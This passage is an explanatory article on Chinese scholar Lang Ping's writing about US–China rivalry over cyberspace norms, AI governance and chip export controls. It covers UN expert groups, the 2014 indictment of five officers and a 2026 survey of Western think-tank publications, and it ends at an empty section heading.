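# Lang Ping on US–China competition over setting technology rules

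## Who is Lang Ping, and what does it mean to set the rules for a technology?

Lang Ping (郎平) is a Chinese scholar of international politics who studies how countries make rules for cyberspace, digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Lang works in Beijing at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and is not the volleyball coach of the same name. Much of Lang's work is about the rivalry between the United States and China over who shapes the treaties, standards and laws that other countries have to adapt to, and whether the two can agree on any.

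In 2014 Lang was an associate research fellow and deputy director of the institute's office for international political theory. By 2024 Lang was a full research fellow and ran the institute's national security research office, according to the byline of an interview in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a set of short pieces from the website China Social Sciences Network. A journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai gives Lang's most recent title as senior fellow and director of the Security Studies Division, which is probably the same office in another translation. The note under *Developing ICT key to securing cyberspace* (2019), an opinion piece Lang wrote for the newspaper China Daily, lists Lang as vice-director of the whole institute, which doesn't match any of the other publications.

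### A state academy and its scholars

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, China's national research body for the social sciences and humanities, belongs to the state and answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its scholars publish in journals and also write for officials. According to an online profile from the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the academy's teaching arm, one scholar at a sister institute has worked on projects for the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the National Security Commission and the foreign and commerce ministries. The same scholar has won more than ten academy prizes for sending information to higher authorities, and a central leader wrote a comment on one report. The example shows that academy scholars can reach officials and are rewarded for doing so, but not that anyone in government acts on what Lang writes.

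Lang's institute also takes part in China's efforts to promote its ideas abroad. It helped organise the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Global Governance in a Globalized World* (2021), a forum marking fifty years since the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations. It was also one of fifteen institutions behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), prepared for the World Internet Conference, which China hosts.

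Even so, a scholar's article is not government policy, which the government announces in its own documents. Scholars' accounts can differ in emphasis from those documents, as they do with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. In the 2024 interview, Lang reads the Initiative mainly as a way of guarding against risk. Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, writes in the same collection that its purpose is to balance security with development. The text supports both readings, but it also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that block AI supply chains, a clause that neither scholar discusses at length.

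So two well-placed people can draw different priorities from the same official text. Their writing is good evidence of what Chinese specialists are considering, but weaker evidence of what they reject. Scholars at a state academy are unlikely to dissent openly from the leadership, and their silence on a point may mean agreement, caution or lack of interest.

### The three main texts

Lang's 2014 paper on rules for cyberspace appeared in a Shanghai policy journal. It is an academic article for foreign-policy specialists, from before AI was on the diplomatic agenda.

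The 2025 essay addresses a wider public. It first came out in the English edition of Contemporary World, a Chinese magazine on international affairs, so it went to foreign readers from the start. The Brazilian journal Princípios then ran a Portuguese translation, Lang (2025), *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial* (on how far the worldwide governance of AI has come, what stands in its way and what China contributes), in a special section on AI and other disruptive technologies. Princípios received the text on 21 August 2025 and accepted it two days later, which is normal for reprinting an essay but would be very quick for refereeing research. Lang lists the 2024 report on global AI governance among China's contributions without mentioning that Lang's own institute helped produce it.

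Lang wrote the 2026 study with Zhang Mengxi, a doctoral candidate at the academy's university. It appears in the first issue of Global AI Innovative Governance, a journal that Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance publishes with Shanghai People's Publishing House. The Shanghai city government supports the centre. Fudan's president, Jin Li, wrote in the opening message that the journal should advance "a Chinese approach to AI governance" and bring together scholars, policy researchers, engineers and businesspeople from China and abroad.

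The study is a literature survey. Lang and Zhang collected 911 publications on AI that seven Western think tanks, six American and one Belgian, released between January 2023 and April 2026. They sorted them by theme and summarised the main opinions, with the stated aim of drawing lessons for China. Criticism of American policy in the survey very often comes from an American whose view Lang and Zhang are reporting. Its inclusion shows that they found the view worth passing on to Chinese readers, but does not show whether they share it.

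### Kinds of rule

Setting the rules for a technology means writing the treaties, norms, technical standards and regulations that govern it across borders. These vary widely in how binding they are and in who gets to write them.

A treaty binds the states that join it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, obliges its members to make breaking into computer systems a crime under their own law and to help one another with investigations.

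Governments that cannot get a treaty, or do not want one, often settle for a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour for states that need not be legally binding. Much of this work has taken place in the UN Groups of Governmental Experts, which the General Assembly has set up since 2004 to discuss state conduct in cyberspace. The group that reported in 2015 agreed that states should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure in breach of their international obligations. No court enforces this norm, but a government that ignores it risks its reputation and a response from the victim. Even so, Hollis and Finnemore (2017) found in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* that states were increasingly turning to norms as their preferred tool.

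A technical standard is a specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. For example, the Internet Protocol sets out how networks address and pass on data. In 2019 Chinese engineers proposed a replacement, New IP, at a UN telecommunications forum, and China shelved it when Western governments objected fiercely. *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal opinion piece, urges Washington to take standards more seriously. It describes New IP as a design for surveillance and censorship, which is the opponents' account.

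New IP was an unusually political standard. Geng (2021), in *网络空间技术标准建设及其对国际宏观规则制定的启示*, argues that technical standards are normally easier to agree on than broader international rules for cyberspace. The supply chain is global, so everybody loses if equipment stops working together, and non-governmental bodies control much of the internet's core. Broad rules on state behaviour lack these advantages. Governments disagree over power and over how to run a network, and the rules that do exist are hard to enforce.

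A country's domestic regulation can affect foreign companies because markets cross borders. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Lang's essay calls the first comprehensive legal framework for AI, applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, including developers in California or Hangzhou. In the 2024 interview, Lang says that how a state writes its AI policy is a matter for that state, although it often has to consider how others will react.

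Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring specified goods, software or know-how abroad. The most important here are the American limits on advanced chips for China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*: fewer chips mean less computing power, which makes it harder for China to train the most advanced models independently. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objects that the controls cut American firms off from a huge market and speed up China's drive to make its own chips.

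An export control is a rule that one government makes alone. It is also a tool of decoupling, the deliberate separation of two countries' technology supply chains, markets, data flows or research. Cai and Wang's *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (2025), a critical Chinese account of American strategy, lists others: screening investment in both directions, closing markets, restricting scientific exchange and building technology alliances. A Chinese scholar writing in China Daily in August 2025 describes a contest in which Washington holds the initiative and Beijing mostly reacts.

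That description leaves out some of what Beijing does. Zhang (2026), in a commentary for the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, reports that China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked Meta's proposed purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China. This was in spring 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Even if the decision was a reaction to American pressure, it is still a form of separation, because it keeps a company that started in China from coming under American ownership.

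### What a country gains by writing the rules

A standard often includes techniques that a company has patented, and everyone who builds to the standard may then owe that company a fee. Each new user of a standard also makes it harder for the rest to leave. *技术标准推动网络空间治理研究* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese engineering paper on standards and cyberspace governance, counts patents and this network effect among the sources of standards' power. It finds China weak on both, and short of influence in the international bodies that set standards.

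Lang made a similar complaint in the 2019 China Daily piece, arguing that China had less say in governing cyberspace than its national power and number of internet users justified, which put it at a disadvantage when others made the rules. As part of the remedy, Lang argued that a country needs strong cyber technology of its own before others will listen to it.

Writing the rules also gives a country's companies a head start. They usually comply already, while foreign competitors have to redesign a product, hire lawyers or stay out of the market. The advantage is largest where a rule spreads along with the goods, and both governments appear to see this. An analysis from Fudan University points to an American executive order of July 2025 that offers allies complete AI packages, from hardware and cloud services to models and standards. On the American side, Wong worries in *China's AI Governance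 Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could similarly entrench Chinese standards wherever people adopt them. *Engineering Competition*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further and argues that China is redesigning the institutions in which the competition takes place.

These writers mostly assume that whoever supplies a technology will end up writing its rules. That is plausible, but it did not hold for New IP. The proposal's backers had a large home industry and a UN forum to present it in, but it failed because enough other governments did not want it.

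### Who should hold the pen

China and the United States also disagree about who should make the rules. In the state-led model, governments decide, preferably through the United Nations. In the multi-stakeholder model, governments share the work with companies, technical experts and civil society. The standard example is ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names.

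The state-led model rests on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state has authority over the networks and online information within its borders. *网络主权*, a joint paper by Wuhan University and two other Chinese institutes, presents this as ordinary state sovereignty extended to a new domain. In its account, each state has the right to choose how to run its networks, an equal part in writing international rules, and jurisdiction at home.

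The best argument for the model is about accountability and equality. Citizens expect their government to protect them, and some threats are more than any company or engineer can handle. In 2007 a flood of traffic knocked out the websites of Estonia's government, media and banks for days. The attacking machines were in several countries, and only governments have the legal power to pursue suspects across borders. As for equality, a small country has a seat at the United Nations whether or not it has a technology industry. In a forum open to anyone, the participants with the most resources tend to dominate, and Chinese critics note that many of those are American companies.

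Supporters of the multi-stakeholder model answer that the people who build and run the networks understand them best, and have kept one global internet running among governments that agree on little else. They also distrust the alternative. McKune and Ahmed (2018), in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, argue that Beijing's underlying aim is absolute control over its population's digital experience. On that view, sharing decisions among many groups protects users from their own governments as well as from foreign ones.

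Chinese writers often present the two positions as opposites. *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视* (Qiu, 2023), by a colleague at Lang's institute, contrasts sovereignty with liberalisation, multilateral with multi-stakeholder governance, and the management of online content with freedom of speech. Chinese officials have sometimes been less categorical. Lu Wei, when in charge of regulating China's internet, wrote in HuffPost that the two approaches do not contradict each other, since without agreement among states there would be no forum for stakeholders to join. The Global AI Governance Initiative likewise invites companies, research institutes and individuals to take part, and also supports talks on an international AI body under the United Nations.

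Nanni, in a doctoral thesis on Chinese participation in internet governance, finds that the debate has become less two-sided over the years. It has not gone away, though, and the fear that the internet will split has grown as technological competition between the US and China has become harsher. Nearly everyone now accepts that companies and engineers should take part in internet governance, but there is much less agreement about who decides when they and a government disagree.

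## Why do the United States and China disagree about rules for cyberspace?

Governments argue over who should decide the rules partly because they disagree about what the rules should prevent. In the 2014 paper, Lang sorts the dangers of cyberspace into organised crime, terrorism, ordinary cyber conflict and cyberwar. Lang expects states to cooperate against criminals and terrorists, who threaten every government. Lang expects rivalry over conflict and war, because states are one another's opponents there and a limit that protects one may restrict another.

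Other Chinese analysts have made nearly the same distinction. Lyu (2019), in *Keeping China–U.S. Cyber Conflict Off the Cards*, saw shared interests in fighting cybercrime and cyberterrorism, and thought the worst dangers lay in the security field. The two governments had channels for discussing cyber incidents, but these did not include their militaries. Lyu suggested that the defence ministries also use their existing telephone link for cyber crises.

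Agreeing on rules for cybercrime has been harder than this division suggests. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention and wanted other countries to join it. China stayed out and supported a Russian plan for a new United Nations treaty. The United States voted against opening talks on that treaty in 2019. The General Assembly adopted the resulting UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. China signed it at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups had objected that the treaty would help governments collect electronic evidence on almost any serious offence, including offences that some states use against their critics. A common interest in catching criminals did not stop the two countries from competing over whose treaty to use, but it did eventually produce a binding text. No such text exists for cyber conflict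 between states.

Some acts also fit both of Lang's categories. A company would regard an army officer who breaks into its computers to copy its designs as a thief, but the officer is also an agent of a foreign state. The sharpest dispute of 2014 was about this kind of act.

### How a norm takes hold

Lang explains where rules come from using a model that the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. They described a life cycle in which a norm, such as women's right to vote, passes through three stages. During emergence, campaigners or governments promote a new standard and try to persuade others to adopt it. If enough states do, a cascade follows, in which many more join because they want to look like respectable members of international society. During internalisation, the last stage, officials and lawyers follow the norm as a matter of course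 and hardly anyone argues about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm seldom reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about a third of states have adopted it. Many norms never reach that point. Which states adopt a norm also matters, since some norms are pointless unless the countries best able to break them adopt them too.

Lang placed cyberspace in the first stage. In 2014 governments were still proposing rival rules, and no set had won general acceptance. That helps explain why the two countries fought so hard over non-binding texts. A government can change what a norm will require before the tipping point, but afterwards it mostly has to choose whether to comply.

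The model works well for a campaign against an established practice, such as keeping women from voting. It fits cyberspace less well because several powerful states were promoting incompatible norms at the same time. It was quite possible that each norm would gain its own followers and none would be accepted by everyone.

### Names, addresses and the Dubai conference

Lang describes three levels of the contest, beginning with control of the internet's names and standards. In 2014 ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The department had to approve changes to the root zone, the master list that tells computers where to find addresses ending in .com or .cn. No other government had this power.

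Chinese officials saw this as part of a wider pattern. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, quotes a 2012 article by General Ma Xiaotian, then a deputy chief of China's general staff. Ma wrote that a few countries with superior technology were "trying to hold the authority to set network rules" and that developing countries' networks were under their control. The commission adds that Beijing counts China among the developing countries disadvantaged by this digital divide.

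The dispute led to an open split in Dubai in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a conference to revise its 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia led a proposal, supported by China, to give governments equal rights in managing internet names and numbers. Its sponsors withdrew it, but the final treaty still had provisions on spam and network security, and an attached resolution gave the agency a role in internet policy. Eighty-nine states, including China, signed the treaty, while the United States and fifty-four others did not.

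The United States argued that governments had not built the internet and could easily damage it. Even a seemingly harmless clause on spam would require a government to decide which messages to block in order to act on it. The Commerce Department's contract weakened this argument because it gave the US government some control over the root zone while the United States was telling other governments to stay out of it.

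Washington gave up that privilege when its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. It had announced in March 2014 that it would hand its role to the global multi-stakeholder community, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. China got the end to formal American oversight that it wanted, but not the state-led arrangement it had supported in Dubai. The complaint has lost much of its force, though ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American courts. This outcome doesn't fit a reading of Lang's first level as a struggle that one government or the other had to win.

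### Does existing law cover cyberspace?

The second level is military security, and most of that argument has taken place at the United Nations. It began in 1998, when Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution on information security. Lang divides the debate since then into three phases, which appear to follow changes in the voting record. For the first few years the Assembly passed the Russian text without a vote, although the United States had little enthusiasm for it. From 2005 to 2008 the United States voted against it, and the first UN expert group failed to agree on a report. The Obama administration stopped opposing the resolution in 2009, and expert groups that included both Americans and Chinese agreed on reports in 2010 and 2013.

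By then the two sides were arguing mainly about whether existing law was enough. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan circulated a draft code of conduct for information security at the United Nations, arguing in effect that cyberspace, as a new domain, needed its own rules. The United States answered that the UN Charter and the laws of war applied to cyberattacks as to any other attack, so states should work out how to apply them before writing new rules.

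Both positions suited the governments that held them. Huang, an international lawyer at Wuhan University, argues that Western states stress the parts of existing law that serve their interests, especially human rights law and the rules on the use of force. Huang wants existing law applied in a balanced and fairly cautious way, along with new rules for cyberspace. The Chinese worry about force is serious because if a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, the victim may claim a right to strike back with missiles, and the country with the best intelligence agencies will usually be the one that names the attacker.

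Washington's reply is also strong. The laws of war forbid attacks on hospitals and civilians, and a government that refuses to say these laws apply online leaves both with less protection. The draft code was also a problem for democracies because its sponsors wanted states to cooperate in curbing information that undermines other countries' political and social stability, which would cover a good deal of ordinary journalism.

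In the United Nations report *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2013), the experts declared that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable" to the use of information technology. The USCC counts China and the United States among the fifteen states that affirmed this. Three paragraphs earlier, the experts said that how the norms derived from that law should apply needed further study, and that new norms could follow over time. Lang writes that the report left the application of international law unsettled, which is only half right because it is close to the earlier paragraph but misses the firmer one. The next expert group confirmed in its 2015 United Nations report that the 2013 group had found international law applicable.

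Once China had accepted that the law applied, it could no longer ask for new rules simply to fill a gap. The burden was on China to explain which parts of the law were unsuitable and why.

Each government nevertheless read the 2013 report in its own way. The State Department took it as support for applying the laws of armed conflict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyberspace Cannot Live Without Sovereignty, Says Lu Wei*, an American commentator warned, with good reason, against assuming that China agreed. The experts had also affirmed that state sovereignty applied to conduct online, and the commentator thought Beijing was more likely to stress that. The two ideas appeared in neighbouring paragraphs of the report, followed by a third paragraph that required states to respect human rights while protecting their security.

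### The indictment of five officers

The third level in Lang's account is made up of responses to particular cases. A government that punishes one intrusion and ignores another shows other states where it thinks the limits are, even if those states have never agreed to any. Lang's example is the American indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014.

Relations had looked better a year earlier, when Presidents Obama and Xi discussed cyber security in California in June 2013 and a joint working group held its first meeting in Washington that July. According to Zhou and Wang, the group discussed international rules for cyberspace as well as the two countries' dealings with each other. In the same months, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic spying, including on Chinese targets.

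Then the US Justice Department charged the five officers with breaking into the computers of a trade union and of American companies that made nuclear equipment, solar panels, steel and aluminium. Prosecutors said the officers had taken trade secrets and internal messages that would help Chinese competitors, some of them state-owned. China called the charges a fabrication and suspended the working group. The officers have not been tried because they were never in American custody.

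The American argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of spying. Washington accepts that governments spy on one another for national security, and does so itself on a very large scale. It holds that stealing a company's designs for a rival firm is different because it corrupts ordinary trade. To many in China after Snowden's disclosures, this distinction seemed designed to permit whatever America was already doing. It does suit a country whose companies have more secrets worth stealing, but it also has some merit, because a firm that loses a contract after a foreign army reads its bidding plans has suffered a commercial wrong, even if the two governments also spy on each other.

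In September 2015 China accepted the distinction, at least on paper. Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary espionage. The two governments also resumed regular contact. Kania (2016), in *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, records high-level dialogues on cybercrime in December 2015 and June 2016, and a first meeting of senior experts on international norms in May 2016.

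The effect of the understanding is disputed. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer networks, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Military reorganisation and Xi's campaign against corruption may have contributed as much to the decline as diplomacy did. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

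Even so, the episode does not fit easily with Lang's division of threats. The two governments reached their clearest agreement on an act by soldiers, well within the area where the paper expects rivalry. They did so by treating one kind of state spying more like a crime. American pressure probably helped. The indictment stopped the talks in 2014 but may also have contributed to the later agreement, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the United States was reported to be preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

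### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Lang proposes a gradual approach in which states begin with what all of them accept and say openly which acts are unacceptable. Informal rules can then become habits through repetition. Writers closer to Chinese diplomacy have proposed something similar. An article from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs recommends that states take the easier questions first and study how existing law applies while they develop new norms.

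For a while the UN expert groups did almost exactly this. The 2015 group, which again included China and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, including the one against damaging critical infrastructure. Lyu credits the two countries' overlapping interests for both the 2013 and 2015 reports.

The next group broke down in 2017. According to Creemers (2017), the American representative, Michele Markoff, complained that some states would not affirm that the law of armed conflict, the rules on state responsibility and humanitarian law applied in cyberspace. She concluded that those states believed they could act there without limits. Cuba, which objected publicly, said instead that it feared affirming a right of self-defence would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and excuse unilateral retaliation. With only hard questions left, Lang's gradual method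 has little to offer except patience.

In 2018 the General Assembly set up both a new expert group, which the United States wanted, and an open-ended working group, which Russia and China favoured and any UN member could join. Both groups reached agreement in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, although many diplomats had expected them to produce rival sets of rules. The expert group, which included China, also went further than had been possible in 2017 by noting that international humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, though it called for more study of how and when.

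A second open-ended group agreed in July 2025 to make the discussions permanent, and the UN Global Mechanism on information technology and international security started work in 2026. *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (Wang, 2026) gives the Chinese view that small expert groups wrote the norms through detailed discussion, and groups open to everyone then gave them wider support. China wants to keep both methods, using full sessions for the general agenda and smaller thematic groups for subjects such as data and supply chain security. Wang also said that China was open to a cyber dialogue with the United States.

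This record is better than many Chinese specialists expected. In 2023, Cai and Zhang thought cyberspace governance was slowing down as states formed blocs, treated more questions as security matters, and let the system fragment. All three were happening, but the UN talks continued. Every UN member has endorsed the eleven norms, which puts them well past the tipping point in the model Lang borrows.

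These norms have not become habit. American agencies reported in February 2024 that hackers working for the Chinese state had got into energy, water and transport networks in the United States so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denies it. Wang accused an unnamed country of openly claiming to have damaged another country's critical infrastructure by cyber means during a regional conflict in 2026, and said that the taboo on cyberwar was broken. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) repeats the charge and calls on all states to leave such infrastructure alone. Both governments still appeal to the norm against each other, which they could not do in 2014, but each still suspects the other of preparing to break it.

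### What changed in Lang's later work

Sovereignty remained important in the circles where Lang worked. Lang, Huang and Li Yan were among the ten experts behind the 2021 version of the joint Chinese paper on cyber sovereignty. On this point, its contributors rely on existing law, namely the UN Charter. They also observe that all states extend their sovereignty to cyberspace in practice and differ over how to exercise it. Described this way, the dispute is milder than one between countries that believe in sovereignty and countries that do not. Because this was a group document, it is unclear which of these statements Lang would have made alone.

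The clearest development in Lang's work is the attention to companies. In *Tech Enterprises and the Construction of International Order in Cyberspace* (2024), Yang and Lang compare how Microsoft, Siemens and Huawei have tried to promote cybersecurity norms. As in 2014, the argument is that norms are an effective way to build order because cyberspace still lacks strong binding rules, but now firms as well as governments promote them. In 2017, for example, Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would commit states to protecting civilians from cyberattacks in peacetime.

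Yang and Lang find that the leading companies have become skilled at promoting norms but have trouble getting the rest of their industry to follow. Norms that companies ask their own industry to carry out do better than those they ask of governments. This makes sense, since a firm can change its own products and put pressure on its suppliers, but can only lobby a ministry of defence. Company proposals sometimes enter negotiations between states, where they are exposed to digital competition and geopolitics, and a norm proposed by Huawei or Microsoft is associated with the company's home country.

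Yang and Lang conclude that governments and companies could promote norms together, each using its own strengths. Companies would have a larger role than in a strictly state-led model, but they would not be in charge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs allows for the same arrangement in its 2026 position paper, where it supports the participation of all stakeholders with government in the leading role, and rejects any attempt to replace state governance with private governance. Yang and Lang do not settle what should happen when a company and its own government want different norms. This question becomes more pressing once governments start deciding which foreign customers a technology company may serve.

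## What does Lang say about export controls and decoupling?

Lang has made very few direct arguments about export controls or decoupling. Most of what Lang has published on them is in the 2026 study with Zhang Mengxi, which mainly reports what American researchers think. The study is a useful guide to the American debate, but Lang and Zhang give their own views mostly in the linking passages and the conclusion.

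### How Lang and Zhang made their survey

Lang and Zhang studied how think tanks influence Western policy on AI. They chose seven institutes for their international standing, closeness to policymakers and research ability, relying partly on a 2020 University of Pennsylvania ranking. They searched the institutes' websites for reports, policy briefs, commentaries, interviews and meeting records on AI, starting with material from January 2023 because ChatGPT had just come out. Keyword searches and manual screening left them with 911 items.

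| Institute | Publications | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | 249 | 27.3% |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 169 | 18.6% |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | 167 | 18.3% |
| Brookings Institution | 127 | 13.9% |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 111 | 12.2% |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | 60 | 6.6% |
| Bruegel (Belgium) | 28 | 3.1% |

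The institutes published 150 items in 2023, 234 in 2024 and 391 in 2025. They published another 136 in the first four months of 2026, 38.8% more than in the same months of 2025. Lang and Zhang conclude from this that output is still intensifying, but by their figures it may have levelled off. The 38.8% rise implies that about 98 items appeared between January and April 2025, and so about 293 in the rest of that year. That is nearly 37 a month, compared with 34 a month in early 2026.

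Lang and Zhang read each item and sorted it by hand into one of five themes. Social impact and domestic regulation accounted for 29.5% of the items, national strategy and great-power competition for 27.1%, military applications and security risks for 19.6%, industry and markets for 13.4%, and international cooperation and global governance for 10.3%. The institutes therefore wrote more than two and a half times as much about great-power competition as about cooperation. But each item has only one theme, and a paper on coordinating export controls with allies could reasonably go under either competition or cooperation.

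### The American argument over chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The policy came under new scrutiny in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Lang and Zhang report several responses.

Yasir Atalan of CSIS argued that DeepSeek's success partly reflected earlier failures in carrying out the controls, but that the United States still needed them. The chips DeepSeek used lend some support to the first point. The company reported training the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and Washington banned only a year later. A CSIS report from November 2025 also calls for stronger enforcement, including closer oversight of computing power that customers rent remotely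 and common standards with allies.

According to a commentary that Carnegie researchers helped write, the controls give American and allied companies time to win customers around the world while China is short of chips, provided that Washington helps them sell the "full stack" of chips, cloud services and models together. Lang and Zhang themselves write that AI has a Matthew effect, meaning that whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead. If so, even a short delay could matter a great deal. But they also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compares the competition to a marathon and wants the United States to concentrate on spreading AI through its economy. On his view, a lead of a year or two in building models matters less.

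Other researchers worry that controls will backfire. A May 2023 CSIS report warned that ineffective controls could spur rivals to develop their own technology and leave Washington less able to see where technology goes. Han, Jiang and Mei offer some evidence on this in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2026). They found that American sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese companies and their customers, but that the targets' suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions, presumably because Chinese buyers needed them more. They also found that decoupling led Chinese firms to patent more but earn less, as they spent money reinventing things they could once have bought.

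This partly supports both sides. Controls hurt China, as their defenders intend, but they also strengthen the industries China would need to do without American technology. Han and colleagues studied sanctions broadly, so their results do not show which effect is larger for AI chips, which are unusually hard to make.

In a commentary for RAND, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose renting chips to China instead of selling them. A Chinese company would use the chips over the internet while they stayed in a data centre outside its control. Washington could order the cloud provider to cut off a customer, whereas it cannot take back an exported chip. The provider can also measure how much computing a customer uses, though it may be harder to tell what the customer is training. The main weakness is that, although renting might slow the move to Chinese chips, Chinese companies would still have good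 reason not to depend on a service that a foreign government can switch off.

Navin Girishankar of CSIS proposes giving countries access to leading chips only if they agree to settle AI-enabled exports in dollars. Lang and Zhang report this without comment. The proposal would turn export controls, which Washington justifies on security grounds, into a tool of monetary policy, and Chinese critics already suspect that American controls serve aims beyond security.

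Lang and Zhang present this as an intense debate among multiple think tanks, but four of the five works they cite in their main passage on controls come from CSIS. The fifth is from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is outside their sample. They cite nothing from CSET in that passage, although it is their second-largest source and works extensively on technology competition with China. The passage therefore describes disagreement within CSIS better than the range of American opinion.

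### From containing China to winning other markets

In their conclusion, Lang and Zhang infer that Western researchers have become more pragmatic. They think these researchers now write less about containing competitors and more about strengthening alliances, winning markets, and spreading Western technology while still holding back key technologies.

There is good evidence for part of this. The American plan to export complete AI packages dates from July 2025, and in the same month Carnegie published a strategy for selling AI to developing countries. But the study does not break down themes by year, so it cannot be used to show that attention moved from one subject to the other. The dates of the cited works do not form a clear sequence either, since CSIS warned about ineffective controls in 2023 and called for tougher enforcement in late 2025.

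The change may also be smaller than it looks. When a country builds its data centres with American chips and cloud services, Huawei loses a customer. Selling to third countries can therefore serve the old aim of limiting China in a way those countries are more likely to welcome.

### Problems with the method

"Western" in this study mostly means American. RAND's European branch and Carnegie's Brussels centre add some European work, but Bruegel supplied just 28 items.

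Using the 2020 ranking is understandable because it was the last in its series, but it misses organisations that became important later. For example, former officials of the first Trump administration founded the America First Policy Institute in 2021, and several of its leading figures joined the second administration. A reader who wants to know what that administration might do next would probably want the institute in the sample.

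Lang and Zhang do not report any check on their sorting. Researchers who classify documents by hand often have two people sort the same items separately and report how often they agree. Without such a figure, it is hard to know whether another reader would also have put 27.1% of the items under great-power competition.

Some of the references are also unreliable. Atalan's commentary appears twice with dates almost a year apart, and the second reference links to a different CSIS report. Lang and Zhang attribute *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* to Carnegie, though their footnote names the Foundation for American Innovation as publisher. These errors do not change the general picture, but it is safer to check the original before quoting an American view from the study.

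A larger problem is that Lang and Zhang set out to explore influence on policy, which counting publications cannot show. They also mention as evidence that researchers take government jobs and testify to Congress, and that American national security strategies overlap with RAND's research. But the government commissions much of RAND's work, so the overlap could mean that RAND influences officials or that officials tell RAND what to study. To tell which, someone would have to trace particular proposals from a think-tank paper into a rule.

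### How much Lang has argued directly

Lang does not appear to have written an article devoted to decoupling or export controls, although one may exist in Chinese. Lang's 2025 essay is about international AI governance in general. The study comes closest to a position in forecasting that controls on advanced chips, cloud computing and frontier models will become more institutionalised and more finely adjusted. The forecast does not indicate whether Lang thinks the controls are justified or how China should respond to them.

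Other Chinese scholars have been much more direct. In a 2022 column for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Hao Min also reviewed American think-tank reports, one from Carnegie and one from Harvard's Belfer Center. The Carnegie report described a partial decoupling driven mainly by Washington, whose officials could block trade by citing broad ideas such as national security. The Harvard report called for a narrower and more objective test of what counts as a security threat. In Hao's own view, decoupling was meant to slow China's technological progress and push the country out of high-end supply chains, and had more to do with American supremacy than with real security needs.

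Wang Ziyuan (2025) of China Foreign Affairs University, in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, instead blames decoupling on mutual suspicion. Wang describes a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another. Snowden's disclosures convinced Beijing that the United States was exploiting global data flows, so it tightened control over data and technology companies at home. American officials concluded that a rival government could direct those companies and moved to keep Huawei and others out of US networks. Beijing read that as hostility and began building its own digital infrastructure. In Wang's account, this could happen without either government wanting decoupling at the start.

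Wang's account explains the exclusion of Huawei better than it explains chip controls, because a Chinese supplier inside an American network might give Beijing access to data, while selling a chip to China does not. The case for chip controls was always more about relative power. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. His statement gives Hao's argument some support, but Sullivan regarded the lead as a matter of national security, so it is hard to separate the pursuit of power from concern about security.

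Hao's column shows that a Chinese scholar can review American think tanks and still take a side. Lang and Zhang, writing in a journal partly for foreign readers, chose not to take one.

### Both governments now use export controls

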